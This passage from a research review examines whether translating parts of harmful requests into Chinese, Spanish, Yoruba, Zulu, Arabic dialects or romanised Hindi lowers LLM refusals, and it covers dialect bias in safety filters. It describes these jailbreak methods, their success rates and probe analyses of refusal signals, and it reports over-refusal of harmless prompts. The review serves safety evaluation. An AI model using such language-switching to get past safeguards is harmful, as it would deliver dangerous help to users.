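| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5% | 0.5 (0.0 to 1.6) | 1.6 (−0.5 to 4.2) |
| Mistral Small 4 | 88.4% | 13.7 (8.4 to 18.9) | 2.6 (−3.2 to 8.4) |

Mistral in Spanish is the clearest case. According to a second judge model's labels, it refused 88.9% of the requests when they were entirely in English and 88.4% when only the instruction was in Spanish. It refused 76.3% when only the harmful content was in Spanish, and translating the instruction as well made no further difference (77.9%).

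When the models stopped refusing, they seem to have mostly given harmful help rather than confused answers. Mistral gave unsafe answers to 11.1% of the English requests, 11.6% of those with the instruction in Spanish and 22.6% of those with the harmful content in Spanish. Gemini's rates were 3.2%, 3.7% and 9.6%.

GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97.4% of the requests in each of the nine versions. It may recognise harm in all three languages, or it may refuse these requests so readily that removing a trigger word doesn't change its response. The swap can't distinguish between these explanations when a model refuses nearly everything.

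### Why the main result is inconclusive

Three of the four swaps in the main analysis have effects of about 5 points, with confidence intervals that exclude zero. But none is statistically significant after the Holm correction for multiple tests.

Each swap result depends on very few requests. Gemini treated only 14 requests differently in the two Spanish comparisons, refusing 12 only when the instruction was in Spanish and 2 only when the harmful content was. That split has a p-value of 0.013, the second-smallest of the six planned tests, so the correction for multiple tests multiplies it by five, giving 0.065. If one more request had fallen on the larger side, the corrected value would have been about 0.037, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Under the second judge, the Spanish swaps for Gemini and DeepSeek both fall below the threshold, at 0.017 and 0.025. These results are consistent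 with a real but modest effect, but the planned analysis doesn't establish one.

The Mistral result in Spanish is much stronger. Of the 30 requests that Mistral treated differently, 28 went in the predicted direction. The result remains significant even after correcting for all twelve swaps and language comparisons for the four models. It is still exploratory, because the researchers added Mistral after the main analysis and reused the same requests.

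There is firmer evidence that the language of the harmful content affects refusals in Gemini and DeepSeek. Averaged over the three instruction languages, Gemini's refusals fell by 8.3 points when the harmful content was in Chinese instead of English, and by 6.7 points when it was in Spanish. DeepSeek's fell by 6.3 points for Spanish. All three drops remained significant after correction for 46 tests. Translating the instruction lowered refusals by only 1.1 to 2.3 points in these two models, and none of those drops was distinguishable from zero.

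The swap directly compares the effects of the harmful content and the instruction, and for Gemini and DeepSeek the difference between them isn't statistically significant. So the results don't establish that the harmful content matters more than the instruction in these two models, even if only the harmful content has a significant effect when each is tested separately. The small effects for the instruction do suggest that phrases like "write a script" aren't major triggers in these models, at least when the harmful content is as plain as it is here.

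DeepSeek's results also differ between languages. Its Spanish swap exceeds its Chinese swap by 5.8 points, a difference that passes both corrections. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so its model may have seen more harmful requests in Chinese during safety training. Zhou and colleagues raise uneven exposure to languages as a possible explanation but had no training data to test it. Mistral fits this explanation poorly because its Spanish swap is the largest of all, though one might expect a French company's models to handle Spanish well.

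### Could something other than trigger words explain the swaps?

The harmful content is longer than the instruction, so translating it puts more foreign text in the request than translating the instruction does. Across all the requests the researchers built, the harmful content averaged 14.3 characters in Chinese and the instruction averaged 5.3. Among the 190 requests in the analysis, the instruction averaged 6.1 characters.

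If refusals dropped in proportion to the amount of Chinese text, translating the instruction should have about two-fifths of the effect of translating the harmful content. For Gemini, that would be around 3.5 points. The measured effects of translating the instruction were smaller, but they aren't precise enough to rule this out. Length alone can't explain DeepSeek's result, because the harmful content was longer than the instruction in Chinese too, yet swapping the languages had almost no effect. A better test would translate equal amounts of text in each part.

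The translations also differed in quality. Zhou and colleagues translated each part back into English and measured how closely its letters matched the original, with 1 meaning identical. The instructions scored higher than the harmful content in both Chinese (0.81 against 0.76) and Spanish (0.90 against 0.88). Perhaps the models refused less because translation had made the harmful content less clear.

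To check whether translation quality explained the effect of swapping the languages, the researchers split the requests by whether the instruction or the harmful content was translated better. All three 5-point effects stayed positive in both groups. For Gemini in Spanish, the effect was 6.2 points on the 145 requests with better-translated instructions and 2.3 points on the 43 with better-translated harmful content. Translation quality probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but the second group is too small to show how much translation quality might explain.

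The models may also have misunderstood the requests, because foreign words make English sentences harder for them to understand. In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced nouns in standard reading and knowledge tests with words from other languages. Arabic nouns in English text lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 59% to 48%. The opposite mixture often helped. For example, English nouns in Arabic text raised the accuracy of a small Mistral model from 35% to 48%. This fits the earlier finding that adding English to requests in African languages reduced deflections. It also means that Zhou and colleagues tested the mixture that is harder for models.

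They also asked Gemini, in separate conversations, to restate both parts of each prompt, and it did so correctly for 70.4% of them. Among requests that it restated correctly in both versions, the gap between versions was 4.6 points for Spanish and 6.0 for Chinese, close to the original 5.3. Such filtering can create misleading differences, as the hypothetical test of plain and technical requests showed, but here it gives no sign that misreading caused the gap. The rise in unsafe answers also counts against misreading, since a model that misunderstood a request would be less likely to give useful help with it.

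The study can't show whether the effect is specific to harm. A model might become less likely to refuse any request when the main verb phrase is in Spanish, with no change in its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Only 50 harmless requests passed the checks. If the answers to harmless requests varied as much as Gemini's answers to harmful ones, the study would need about 200 harmless requests to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point swap.

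Nawal and colleagues used a larger set of harmless requests, but they translated whole requests. They recorded whether a model agreed to fetch a web page. Translating harmful requests out of English raised the average agreement rate across ten models from 46.9% to 67.4%. In four commercial models, the rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, while the rate for harmless ones stayed near 95%. The models clearly became less selective, but a general increase in willingness to fetch pages could explain this, because the harmless rate had almost no room to rise.

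The same experiment varied the language of the page. Translating the page while leaving the request in English did not consistently increase harmful answers across eight models. The language of the request therefore seems to matter more than the language of the material a model reads while answering it.

### Translating only the nouns

An earlier study by the same group, *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), mixed the languages differently. It tested five models on 370 harmful requests in the original English and four other forms: an English paraphrase, a full Chinese translation, an indirect or hypothetical version, and a mixed version. A program made the mixed version by keeping the English grammar and translating noun phrases into Chinese, so the Python question might become "How do I kill 一个 Python 进程 that has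 frozen?"

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, mixed | Refused, Chinese | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, mixed | Unsafe, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.2% | 89.2% | 80.8% | 7.6% | 7.3% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 91.6% | 88.6% | 5.4% | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 76.8% | 72.4% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 63.2% | 58.6% | 14.9% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
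| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.3% | 76.5% | 75.4% | 18.9% | 19.2% | 20.0% |

On average, translating only the noun phrases into Chinese lowered refusals by 2.3 points, compared with 6.6 for translating everything. This is compatible with the trigger-word explanation, because verbs such as "kill" stayed in English, but it is weak evidence. Nouns can be trigger words too, and the mixed version contained less Chinese than the full translation. No version had the verbs in Chinese and the nouns in English.

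None of the mixed versions reliably increased unsafe answers. Across all the forms, six of the 20 comparisons with the original English wording were still significant after correction for multiple testing, and most of those showed fewer unsafe answers. The only significant increase was for GPT-4o-mini in full Chinese.

Some of the apparent improvements may come from a length limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused less and gave fewer unsafe answers when the request mixed languages, so the share of its answers that were neither refusals nor unsafe rose from roughly 14% to 30%. The researchers limited all answers to 256 tokens and acknowledge that this could cut off a long answer before anything harmful appeared. Their October study allowed 4,096 tokens.

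The averages also hide changes in how models answered individual requests. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of the requests got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other form. Four extra forms give a model four extra chances to give an unsafe answer at random, so Zhou and colleagues gave two of the models the original wording five times. The text of the answers often changed, but no request went from a safe answer to an unsafe one. The changes between forms therefore seem to be caused by the wording, at least in those two models.

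Harmless requests were just as unstable. In a separate set of 250, the models refused 6% to 18% of the requests in some other form despite answering them in the original wording. So a form gap near zero can mean that a model treats both forms alike, or that it becomes stricter on some requests and more lenient on others.

The two studies drew on the same pool of harmful requests, but their refusal rates in English differ widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 80.0% in August and 95.8% in October. The October checks removed every request about copyright, which models often comply with, and the judge and length limit also changed. The October requests are probably more openly harmful than the full pool, so they are more likely to contain words that trigger a refusal. The swaps might have less effect on requests with subtler wording.

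### Translating only what makes a request harmful

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) isolated the harmful words more precisely. They took 385 harmful requests in English and had GPT-5.4 write a harmless twin of each, with the same sentence structure and about the same length. They translated only the stretch of words that differed between the twins. If the twins were "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I start a Python process?", only "kill" and "start" would change language.

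The study covers 18 languages and three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B). It counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. By this measure, requests with only the harmful words in Yoruba succeeded 82% of the time with Llama and 62% with Aya. The rates for Zulu were similar (85% and 62%), and those for Guaraní, a language of Paraguay, were lower (46% and 42%). Fully translated requests succeeded with Llama 100% of the time in Yoruba and 97% in Zulu, so translating only the harmful words had most of the effect of translating everything.

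These numbers are much larger than those from Zhou and colleagues, but they don't measure the same thing. An answer that didn't address the request would count as a success, because the check for coherence looked only at its language, characters and length. Two other Llama models refused none of the Yoruba requests in the study of African languages described earlier, often because they had understood so little. Some of the 82% is probably due to confusion too.

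The researchers built the mixed sentences in a way that makes confusion more likely. They translated the words inside each stretch but kept them in English order. In one harmless example, the Japanese for "encouraging peace and support toward" appears in the middle of an English sentence with the verb before its object. Japanese puts the verb after its object, so few bilingual speakers would write this.

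There is also no version that leaves the harmful words in English and translates the rest. The results show that changing the language of a few important words can sharply reduce refusals, but they don't show that changing other words would have less effect. Ifebi and colleagues pair every harmful request with a harmless twin but don't report refusal rates for the twins, so we can't calculate selectivity.

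In some cases, script mattered even more than language. With requests fully translated into Hindi, attacks on Llama succeeded 15% of the time in Hindi script and 99% in Latin letters. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters, so the Latin-letter version is closer to ordinary use than the mixed sentences. Some of these successes, too, may be misreadings.

### What happens inside the models

Ifebi and colleagues used the twins to look for the point where refusal fails. A model represents a request as long lists of numbers, called *activations*, which it updates layer by layer. The researchers trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the request is harmful. They scored it by the chance that it would rate a random harmful request as more likely to be harmful than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5.

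For most languages, the probes scored at least 0.85 from the early layers onward, including languages such as Turkish and Swahili, in which the models often failed to refuse. For Yoruba and Zulu, the scores fell close to 0.5 in the later layers. A model can therefore contain information that a request is harmful and still not refuse it. In the languages with the least training text, that information may be missing.

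They next estimated a *refusal direction* from English requests:

r = (h̄_refused − h̄_answered) / ‖h̄_refused − h̄_answered‖

where h̄ is the average of the activations for requests that the model refused or answered. In their account, a model refuses when the activations h for a request reach far enough along this direction, meaning that r · h exceeds a threshold. Harmful requests in low-resource languages often fell short. The patterns that marked harm in those languages were also nearly at right angles to the English pattern, at about 85 to 90 degrees, compared with 40 to 65 degrees for major languages such as Spanish. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the refusal mechanism still works but receives too weak a signal.

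This explanation is plausible but incomplete. If a weak harm signal were the main problem, languages with a stronger signal should have a stronger push towards refusal. In Qwen they did, but in Llama and Aya the correlation was strongly negative (−0.68 and −0.79). Probes trained on a few hundred examples can also differ by chance, which would exaggerate the angles between languages. The researchers didn't change the activations to see whether refusals returned, so the evidence is only correlational.

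Ifebi and colleagues suggest that switching languages within a sentence disrupts how a model identifies the language it is reading. But they measured the harm and refusal signals on fully translated requests rather than mixed-language ones, and they leave a direct test of this idea to future work.

### Harmful words or the words around them?

The August and October studies and *Minionese* all found that the effect of mixing languages depends heavily on the model and the language. In the large commercial models, mixing English with Chinese or Spanish changed refusal rates by at most a few points. In small open models, mixing English with Yoruba or Zulu eliminated most refusals. The October study and *Minionese* also found that translating only the harmful content can have nearly the same effect as translating much more of the request. The August study doesn't contradict this, because its mixed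 version left many of the harmful words in English.

An older experiment suggests the opposite. Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, scored each word in a set of English questions by how much it added to an automatic toxicity rating. They then translated either the most toxic words or fairly neutral ones. When they translated neutral words, Mistral 7B gave unsafe answers about 64% of the time on average across ten languages. When they translated only the most toxic word, the rate was 28% for Bengali and 51% for Spanish. Translating the two most toxic words lowered those rates to 18% and 39%. Fully mixed questions had the highest average rate of unsafe answers, at 72%. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the context of a toxic word does more to prevent harmful answers than the word itself.

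That would be a serious problem for the trigger-word explanation if the researchers had counted refusals, but they counted offensive or harmful content, and a question that loses its most insulting word may get a milder answer. In one of their examples, the Bengali replacement for "psychopaths" meant roughly "mad", and the model wrote about people who pretend to be mad. They also told the model to answer in mixed language and give no results for unchanged English questions answered that way, so the high rate for neutral words could come partly from the language of the answers.

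English-only tests avoid these problems. Zhang and colleagues studied how eight small open models react to individual words. They also replaced one word in harmful requests, usually the word that named the harm, with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusals fell by 8 to 23 points, depending on the model, though the language stayed the same and the length changed little. Mistral's Spanish swap of 13.7 points is within that range. So a model's reaction to one or two English words alone could produce the larger swaps.

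However, a synonym can soften a request in a way that a faithful translation doesn't, and for a quarter of the harmful requests there was no harmless-sounding synonym. Zhang and colleagues propose also measuring how models react to words in other languages. This would show whether a model reacts as strongly to "matar" as to "kill". If it does, translating the word should make little difference.

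## Do models refuse differently when a request is in dialect?

Putting a request into dialect usually changes a model's response much less than translating it into another language. When researchers put harmful requests into dialect, the average rate of unsafe answers changed by a few percentage points, and sometimes fell. Haq and Saldías report a far larger effect, which they call a "dialect jailbreak", on harmless prompts, but most of it comes from their choice of baseline.

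### Stating an identity or sounding like it

The study's 2,219 prompts are the openings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". The researchers asked two open models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 VL 8B, to respond to each opening in one sentence, and worded the request in six ways.

Three versions gave a short biography in standard English, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", with the user described as Black, White or Singaporean. One version was in AAE ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this") and one in Singlish ("Eh, I need help with this leh"). The control was a plain instruction in standard English with no biography. The Wikipedia text stayed the same throughout.

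Qwen completed every sentence, so the refusal results come only from Gemma. The table covers 2,201 prompts in each version. Haq and Saldías count any response that does not complete the sentence as a refusal, and the last column shows how many of these were outright refusals.

| Version | Counted as refusals | Outright refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Biography, "Black" | 28.9% | 7 |
| Biography, "White" | 20.7% | 15 |
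| Biography, "Singaporean" | 18.8% | 6 |
| Plain standard English | 4.5% | 5 |
| AAE | 5.4% | 3 |
| Singlish | 0.8% | 2 |

The "Black" and "White" biographies differ by only one word, so they give the cleanest comparison. Changing that word added 8.2 points, far more than chance would produce, which shows that Gemma responds to stated race.

Gemma failed to complete 119 sentences when the instruction was in African American English and 100 when it was in plain standard English. This small increase could easily be chance, since treating the two sets as independent samples gives a p-value of about 0.19. When the instruction was in Singlish, failures fell from 100 to 18.

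The claim of a dialect jailbreak is based on a different comparison. Haq and Saldías group the plain instruction, which stands in for the white user, with AAE and Singlish as "implicit" signals of identity, and compare this group with the three biographies. In their regression, the white user's odds of being refused on gender prompts are about 98% lower with the plain instruction than with the biography. Both versions are in standard English, so removing the biography caused the drop, not dialect.

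Their graphs also show refusal probabilities close to zero for all three "implicit" versions, although the raw rate for AAE was 5.4%. The graphs show predictions for a typical prompt, and about two-thirds of the prompts were never refused in any version.

Even the biography's effect is hard to interpret. The biography mentions a job as well as a race, it adds a request for help, and Haq and Saldías placed it in the model's standing instructions. Any of these could have contributed to the 16-point difference between the "White" biography and the plain instruction.

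### Most of the refusals were requests for clarification

Gemma failed to complete 1,743 sentences across the six versions, but it declined outright only 38 times. In the other 1,705 cases, it asked for more context or told the user to finish the prompt, which is closer to deflecting than refusing.

Haq and Saldías reasonably argue that questions should count as refusals, because a user who wanted a sentence and got a question is no better off than one who got a refusal. They also point out that the prompts were identical in every version, so vague prompts can't explain why some versions drew more questions. Gemma completed 706 of the openings in some versions but not in others.

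The words around a prompt can make it look more or less complete, though. If a sales executive asks for help with "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion", part of the message seems to be missing. The plain instruction looks more like an exercise, which Gemma can simply do. This explains the gap between the biographies and the plain instruction without reference to safety training, but it doesn't explain why "Black" drew more questions than "White".

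The outright refusals are the best evidence about safety training, but there are too few to show a dialect effect. Gemma declined five times in response to the plain instruction, three times for AAE and twice for Singlish. The "White" biography led to more outright refusals than the "Black" one.

### Did dialect get past safety training?

Haq and Saldías favour the explanation that safety training reacts to explicit identity words and misses dialect. Their experiment can't properly test this because none of the prompts is a harmful request. Completing a Wikipedia sentence about anarchism, for example, is the right response. Fewer refusals therefore mean less over-refusal, and a model that stopped refusing such prompts in Singlish might still refuse every dangerous request in Singlish. Haq and Saldías leave tests with malicious requests to future work.

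The prompts also used dialect only in the instruction. Words that might make a prompt sensitive, such as the name of a religion or a politician, stayed in standard English. If trigger words control refusals, dialect should have little effect in this design, and AAE did have little effect.

Each dialect had only one instruction. Using it with 2,201 prompts gives a precise estimate of that instruction's effect, but little evidence about other sentences in the dialect. The Singlish instruction uses the word "answer", while the plain one uses "response". That difference alone might make it clearer that the user wants the sentence completed, so the drop from 4.5% to 0.8% may have nothing to do with Singlish grammar.

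Haq and Saldías wrote the dialect instructions with the help of language models and checked them against linguistic descriptions. They didn't hire speakers, who would have varied the wording in ways that are hard to control. The instructions rely on conspicuous signals like "Yo" and "wif" but lack the habitual "be" and the missing "is" that linguists associate with African American English. Haq and Saldías acknowledge that their findings concern a model's reaction to dialect cues and may not apply to real speakers.

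A fairer control would match the dialect instructions' tone and their request for help, such as "Hey, I need some help with this, give me a quick one-sentence response". The AAE figure of 5.4% would be a real drop if 10% of Gemma's responses to that instruction were requests for clarification, but AAE would have had no effect if the rate were 5%.

### Less softened answers

The other main finding concerns what the models wrote when they did complete the sentence. Haq and Saldías used a classifier that estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely a text is to portray its subject negatively. They subtracted the original Wikipedia sentence's score so that accurately describing a grim historical event wouldn't count against a model. This analysis includes Qwen as well as Gemma.

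The answers were more negative than with the plain instruction, by 0.006 for AAE and 0.016 for Singlish. When users stated their identity in a biography, answers to Black or Singaporean users were slightly less negative than answers to white users, by 0.005 and 0.008. The models seem to soften their language when users state a minority identity, but not when users only signal one through dialect.

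These differences are small, and the main figure overstates the role of dialect. Haq and Saldías report that answers were 0.023 more negative on average without a biography than with one. Their other estimates imply that dropping the biography made answers to the white user about 0.011 more negative, with no dialect involved, so roughly half of the average increase would have occurred anyway.

Missing answers also complicate the comparison. The researchers could score only completed sentences, and Gemma left many more incomplete after a biography, especially on politics, so the remaining answers may come from milder prompts. Haq and Saldías recognise this problem, and their regression adjusts for differences between prompts, which should help. The problem matters least when comparing Singlish with the plain instruction, because Gemma completed over 95% of the sentences in both. The Singlish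 result is therefore the strongest evidence that dialect made answers less guarded.

A more negative answer isn't necessarily worse. Haq and Saldías also measured how closely each answer matched the meaning of the Wikipedia original. The Singlish answers were slightly closer than the plain ones (by 0.007), so they may have been more negative because they were more faithful to the source. The AAE answers were a little more negative and slightly further from the original (by 0.003), though a user would hardly notice either difference.

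The examples in the study are weaker evidence. One prompt is about a former member of Congress who went to prison. Haq and Saldías describe the dialect answers as blunter and quote two phrases, about the conviction and the prison term. But in their table of answers, the phrase about the conviction appears only in Qwen's response to the plain standard English instruction. Gemma's Singlish answer mentions neither the conviction nor prison.

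### Harmful requests in five Arabic dialects

Testing whether dialect weakens safeguards requires harmful requests written entirely in dialect. The largest such test is *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), which contains 8,270 harmful requests in Modern Standard Arabic and translations of each into Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic, for a total of 49,620 items.

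Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did the translations, then criticised and revised its own drafts. It initially refused 157 requests, but the researchers completed all but two of them by retrying or switching to another model.

They gave the requests to three models built mainly for Arabic and to the general-purpose Qwen 3.8. The table shows the percentage of answers that a safety classifier labelled unsafe or borderline, averaged over eleven types of harm. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

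| Model | Standard Arabic | Dialects | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4% | 6.6% on average | −0.8 (± 0.9) |
| Fanar 2 | 11.4% | 12.9% on average | +1.5 (± 1.1) |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5% | 25.4% on average | +3.9 (± 1.2) |
| Qwen 3.8 | 1.3% | 3.4% to 5.9% | +2.0 to +4.6 |

Dialect made three of the models less safe and had no clear overall effect on ALLaM. ALLaM was slightly safer in Egyptian and Saudi Arabic than in standard Arabic, by 1.6 and 1.3 points respectively. These results don't support a single rule for how dialect affects safeguards.

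The changes were larger for some types of harm than on average. Rewording the same requests about weapons of mass destruction from standard Arabic into the dialects lowered ALLaM's unsafe rate from 19.5% to 11.4% but raised Karnak's from 42.9% to between 50% and 59%.

More than half of Qwen's overall increase came from requests involving copyright and other intellectual property. Its unsafe rate on these rose from 3.0% in standard Arabic to between 17.5% and 33.1% in the dialects. These requests make up only 166 of the 8,270, but each type of harm counts equally in the average. Without the equal weighting, Qwen's unsafe rate was 1.4% in standard Arabic and 2.5% to 3.6% in the dialects.

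### Could translation or scoring explain the Arabic results?

A poor translation could change the request, and native speakers checked only the Egyptian versions. They rated 120 of these at 4.98 out of 5 for keeping the harmful intent and 4.59 for sounding like real Egyptian Arabic. The changes in Egyptian alone were −1.6 points for ALLaM, +1.5 for Fanar and +3.3 for Karnak. The five-dialect average follows the same pattern, so bad translations into the other four dialects probably don't explain it.

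Uneven scoring is less of a problem here than in most dialect tests, because the three Arabic models nearly always replied in Modern Standard Arabic. People labelled 1,440 of their answers and found that 98.5% were in the standard language, although five-sixths of the requests were in dialect. The classifier therefore scored much the same kind of Arabic whether or not the request was in dialect.

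That classifier, Qwen3Guard, agreed with the human labels on 84.7% of the answers and caught 89% of the unsafe ones. Two alternatives, Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard, caught only 23% and 7%. Qwen 3.8's increase almost disappears with PolyGuard as the judge, but PolyGuard misses 93% of unsafe answers, so its results are weak evidence about a change of a few points.

Abdelnasser and colleagues focus on unsafe answers rather than refusals. Their classifier was less reliable at recognising refusals, matching people's labels on 72.6% of answers. They also removed the harmless prompts from the collections they used, so we can't calculate selectivity.

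### Harmful requests written by Arabic speakers

Zaghouani and colleagues had speakers write their prompts, which avoids the problem of unnatural translation. They gave 500 of these prompts to seven models. The share of answers that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged unsafe ranged from 0.2% for Qwen 3.6 Plus to 4.6% for GPT-4o mini. It was 0.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.0% for the second version of Fanar, which is designed for Arabic.

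These low rates are encouraging, but they don't measure the effect of dialect, because the results combine all 500 prompts, which are in standard Arabic and five dialects. If the sample followed the proportions of the test set, about 260 prompts were in dialect. Even if all 23 of GPT-4o mini's unsafe answers were to dialect prompts, its unsafe-answer rate in dialect would be about 9%. For Qwen 3.6 Plus, the same calculation gives 0.4%.

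That upper limit holds only if the judge, GPT-5.2, labelled the answers correctly. But its agreement with a human was only moderate (the kappa of 0.44 mentioned earlier), and its mistakes tended to be unsafe answers labelled safe. When the measured rate is 1% or 2%, missing a few unsafe answers in every hundred is enough to make the true rate two or three times the measured one. Zaghouani and colleagues therefore describe their rates as conservative.

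### Plain translation into Chinese varieties

Chinese is another useful test because its spoken varieties differ greatly. In *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*, Xu (2026) gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner 50 harmful requests in English, Mandarin, Shanghainese, Cantonese and classical Chinese, an old written language no longer spoken at home. A language model translated the requests, and GPT-4o judged how fully each answer carried out the harmful request.

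| Plain version of the request | Unsafe answers, GPT-4o | Unsafe answers, DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0% to 2% | 2% |
| Mandarin | 2% to 6% | 2% |
| Shanghainese | 2% | 4% |
| Cantonese | 2% | 0% |
| Classical Chinese | 2% | 8% |

The ranges for English and Mandarin come from three runs, one alongside each of the other varieties. The much higher rates elsewhere in the study came from prompt optimisation, not dialect.

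With 50 requests, each unsafe answer adds two percentage points. The highest rate, 8% for classical Chinese, is four unsafe answers, compared with one in English. McNemar's test gives a p-value of at least 0.25 for that difference, whether or not the English answer was to one of the same four requests. GPT-4o's rate for Mandarin varied between 2% and 6% from run to run, a range as wide as most of the differences between varieties. Xu's results therefore rule out a collapse in safeguards when someone simply translates a request into Shanghainese or Cantonese, but a test this small could miss an increase as large as Karnak's.

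The results also come from models that refuse this kind of request very reliably. The 50 requests are from AdvBench, a public collection of blunt harmful instructions released in 2023, so developers have had plenty of time to train on it. Wording might matter more for subtler requests.

### When the dialect belongs to somebody else

A user may also ask a model about text that someone else wrote in dialect. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used 2,019 tweets in AAE, each with a standard English version that crowd workers wrote. They asked three models to rate the content of each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including intelligence, rudeness and laziness.

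Llama 3.1 8B refused 42% of the time when a tweet was in African American English and 39% when it was in standard English. It usually cited a policy against profiling or judging people. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 almost never refused. The study was mainly about covert prejudice in the ratings, and the researchers left refusals out of that analysis.

A gap of three points on 2,019 tweets is borderline significant, with a p-value of about 0.05 if the two sets of tweets are treated as independent samples. How the researchers posed the task had a much larger effect. When they showed Llama both versions of a tweet together and asked it to rate each, it refused only 11% of the time, around 30 points less often than when it saw them separately. If Llama refused because the task involved judging people by their writing, it should have refused at least as often when asked to compare two writers.

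The researchers then trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. Refusals dropped to 5.5% for AAE and 2.9% for standard English, but the gap in percentage points stayed about the same. The training examples all contained scores, which probably taught the model to answer instead of declining.

This experiment is only loosely related to harmful requests, because the instruction was always in standard English and a model might reasonably decline to rate a stranger's intelligence from a tweet. Still, the experiment suggests that dialect in the quoted material makes little difference to whether Llama refuses. Similarly, in the web-page experiment described earlier, the language of the page mattered less than the language of the request.

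### Why some studies find an effect and others don't

The largest reported effect, the "dialect jailbreak", depends on the baseline. Compared with the plain standard instruction, it disappears for AAE and falls to under four points for Singlish. The remaining results vary mainly because of differences between the models. In the Arabic test, every model received the same requests and translations and was scored by the same judge, yet the average change ranged from slightly below zero for ALLaM to nearly four points for Karnak.

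A model that does very well in the standard language can evidently still have gaps in dialect, at least on a narrow topic like copyright. Qwen 3.8 had by far the lowest unsafe rate in standard Arabic, yet its rate rose in all five dialects. Among the three Arabic models, the higher the unsafe rate in standard Arabic, the more it rose in dialect, which fits the expectation that dialect matters most in models with weak safety training.

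Distance from the standard language doesn't predict the results well either. Moroccan Arabic has a particularly distinctive vocabulary, and it was the only dialect in which ALLaM's unsafe rate rose, though the rise wasn't statistically significant. But Fanar's increase was smallest in Moroccan, and Karnak's was largest in Lebanese.

Shared vocabulary may explain why most of the effects are small. Zaghouani and colleagues observe that many harmful expressions are the same or nearly the same in the Arabic dialects and the standard language. Likewise, an AAE version of the question about the frozen process would still contain "kill". A model that relies on trigger words would therefore treat most dialect requests correctly, as would a model that understands them. Translating requests into Yoruba or Zulu removes the familiar words, and small open models then refuse much less often.

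Testers could separate these two possibilities by comparing requests in which the dialect has its own word for the harmful part with requests in which the dialect and the standard language share that word. A model that depends on trigger words should refuse less often only in the first group. The test would also need harmless requests in the same dialect, which the Arabic and Chinese comparisons lack.

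## Do safety filters judge dialects by meaning?

Some safety filters respond to a request's dialect as well as its meaning. Depending on the filter, dialect can lead it to flag more harmless requests or miss more harmful ones. Many companies run these filters alongside a chat model, so a product can treat the same request differently in two dialects even if the model treats both versions alike.

Suppose a chat model refuses 2% of harmless requests in both standard English and a dialect, so a test of the model alone would find no difference between the two. Suppose the product also uses a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests in standard English and 6% in the dialect. If the model and the filter make their mistakes independently, the product turns away about 3% of harmless requests in standard English (1 − 0.98 × 0.99) and about 8% in the dialect (1 − 0.98 × 0.94).

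Widely used filters include OpenAI's moderation tool, Google's Perspective and the open model Llama Guard. According to *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), research on such filters has focused more on whether they catch explicit harm than on whether their verdicts stay the same when only the wording changes.

### Early evidence from social media

In African American English, "his ass" can simply mean "him". Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, report that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%.

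They also trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that crowd workers had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. Among tweets that workers hadn't labelled offensive, the classifier called 46.3% of those in AAE offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English associated with white Americans. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on AAE (94.3% against 87.5%). These figures imply that workers had labelled at least 87% of the AAE test tweets offensive, so a classifier could score well on AAE by calling nearly every tweet offensive.

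Some of the bias came from the labels. In a separate experiment, Sap and colleagues asked workers whether tweets could offend anyone. For AAE tweets, 42.5% of the answers were "yes" when workers saw only the text. This fell to 33.1% when they also learned the tweet's dialect, and to 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Annotators' beliefs matter too. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts better matched the ratings of annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs.

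*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found similar bias in classifiers trained on five collections of tweets. One classifier labelled as offensive 17.3% of tweets by users who mostly wrote in AAE, compared with 6.5% of tweets by users of white-aligned English. Even a classifier trained on labels from feminist and anti-racism activists flagged AAE tweets as sexist nearly twice as often as white-aligned tweets, though both rates were low (2.3% and 1.2%).

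The way researchers collected the tweets probably contributed. Several teams had searched Twitter using lists of hateful terms, including some that AAE speakers use casually. The tweets they collected therefore included many in AAE with words that annotators tended to label as abuse.

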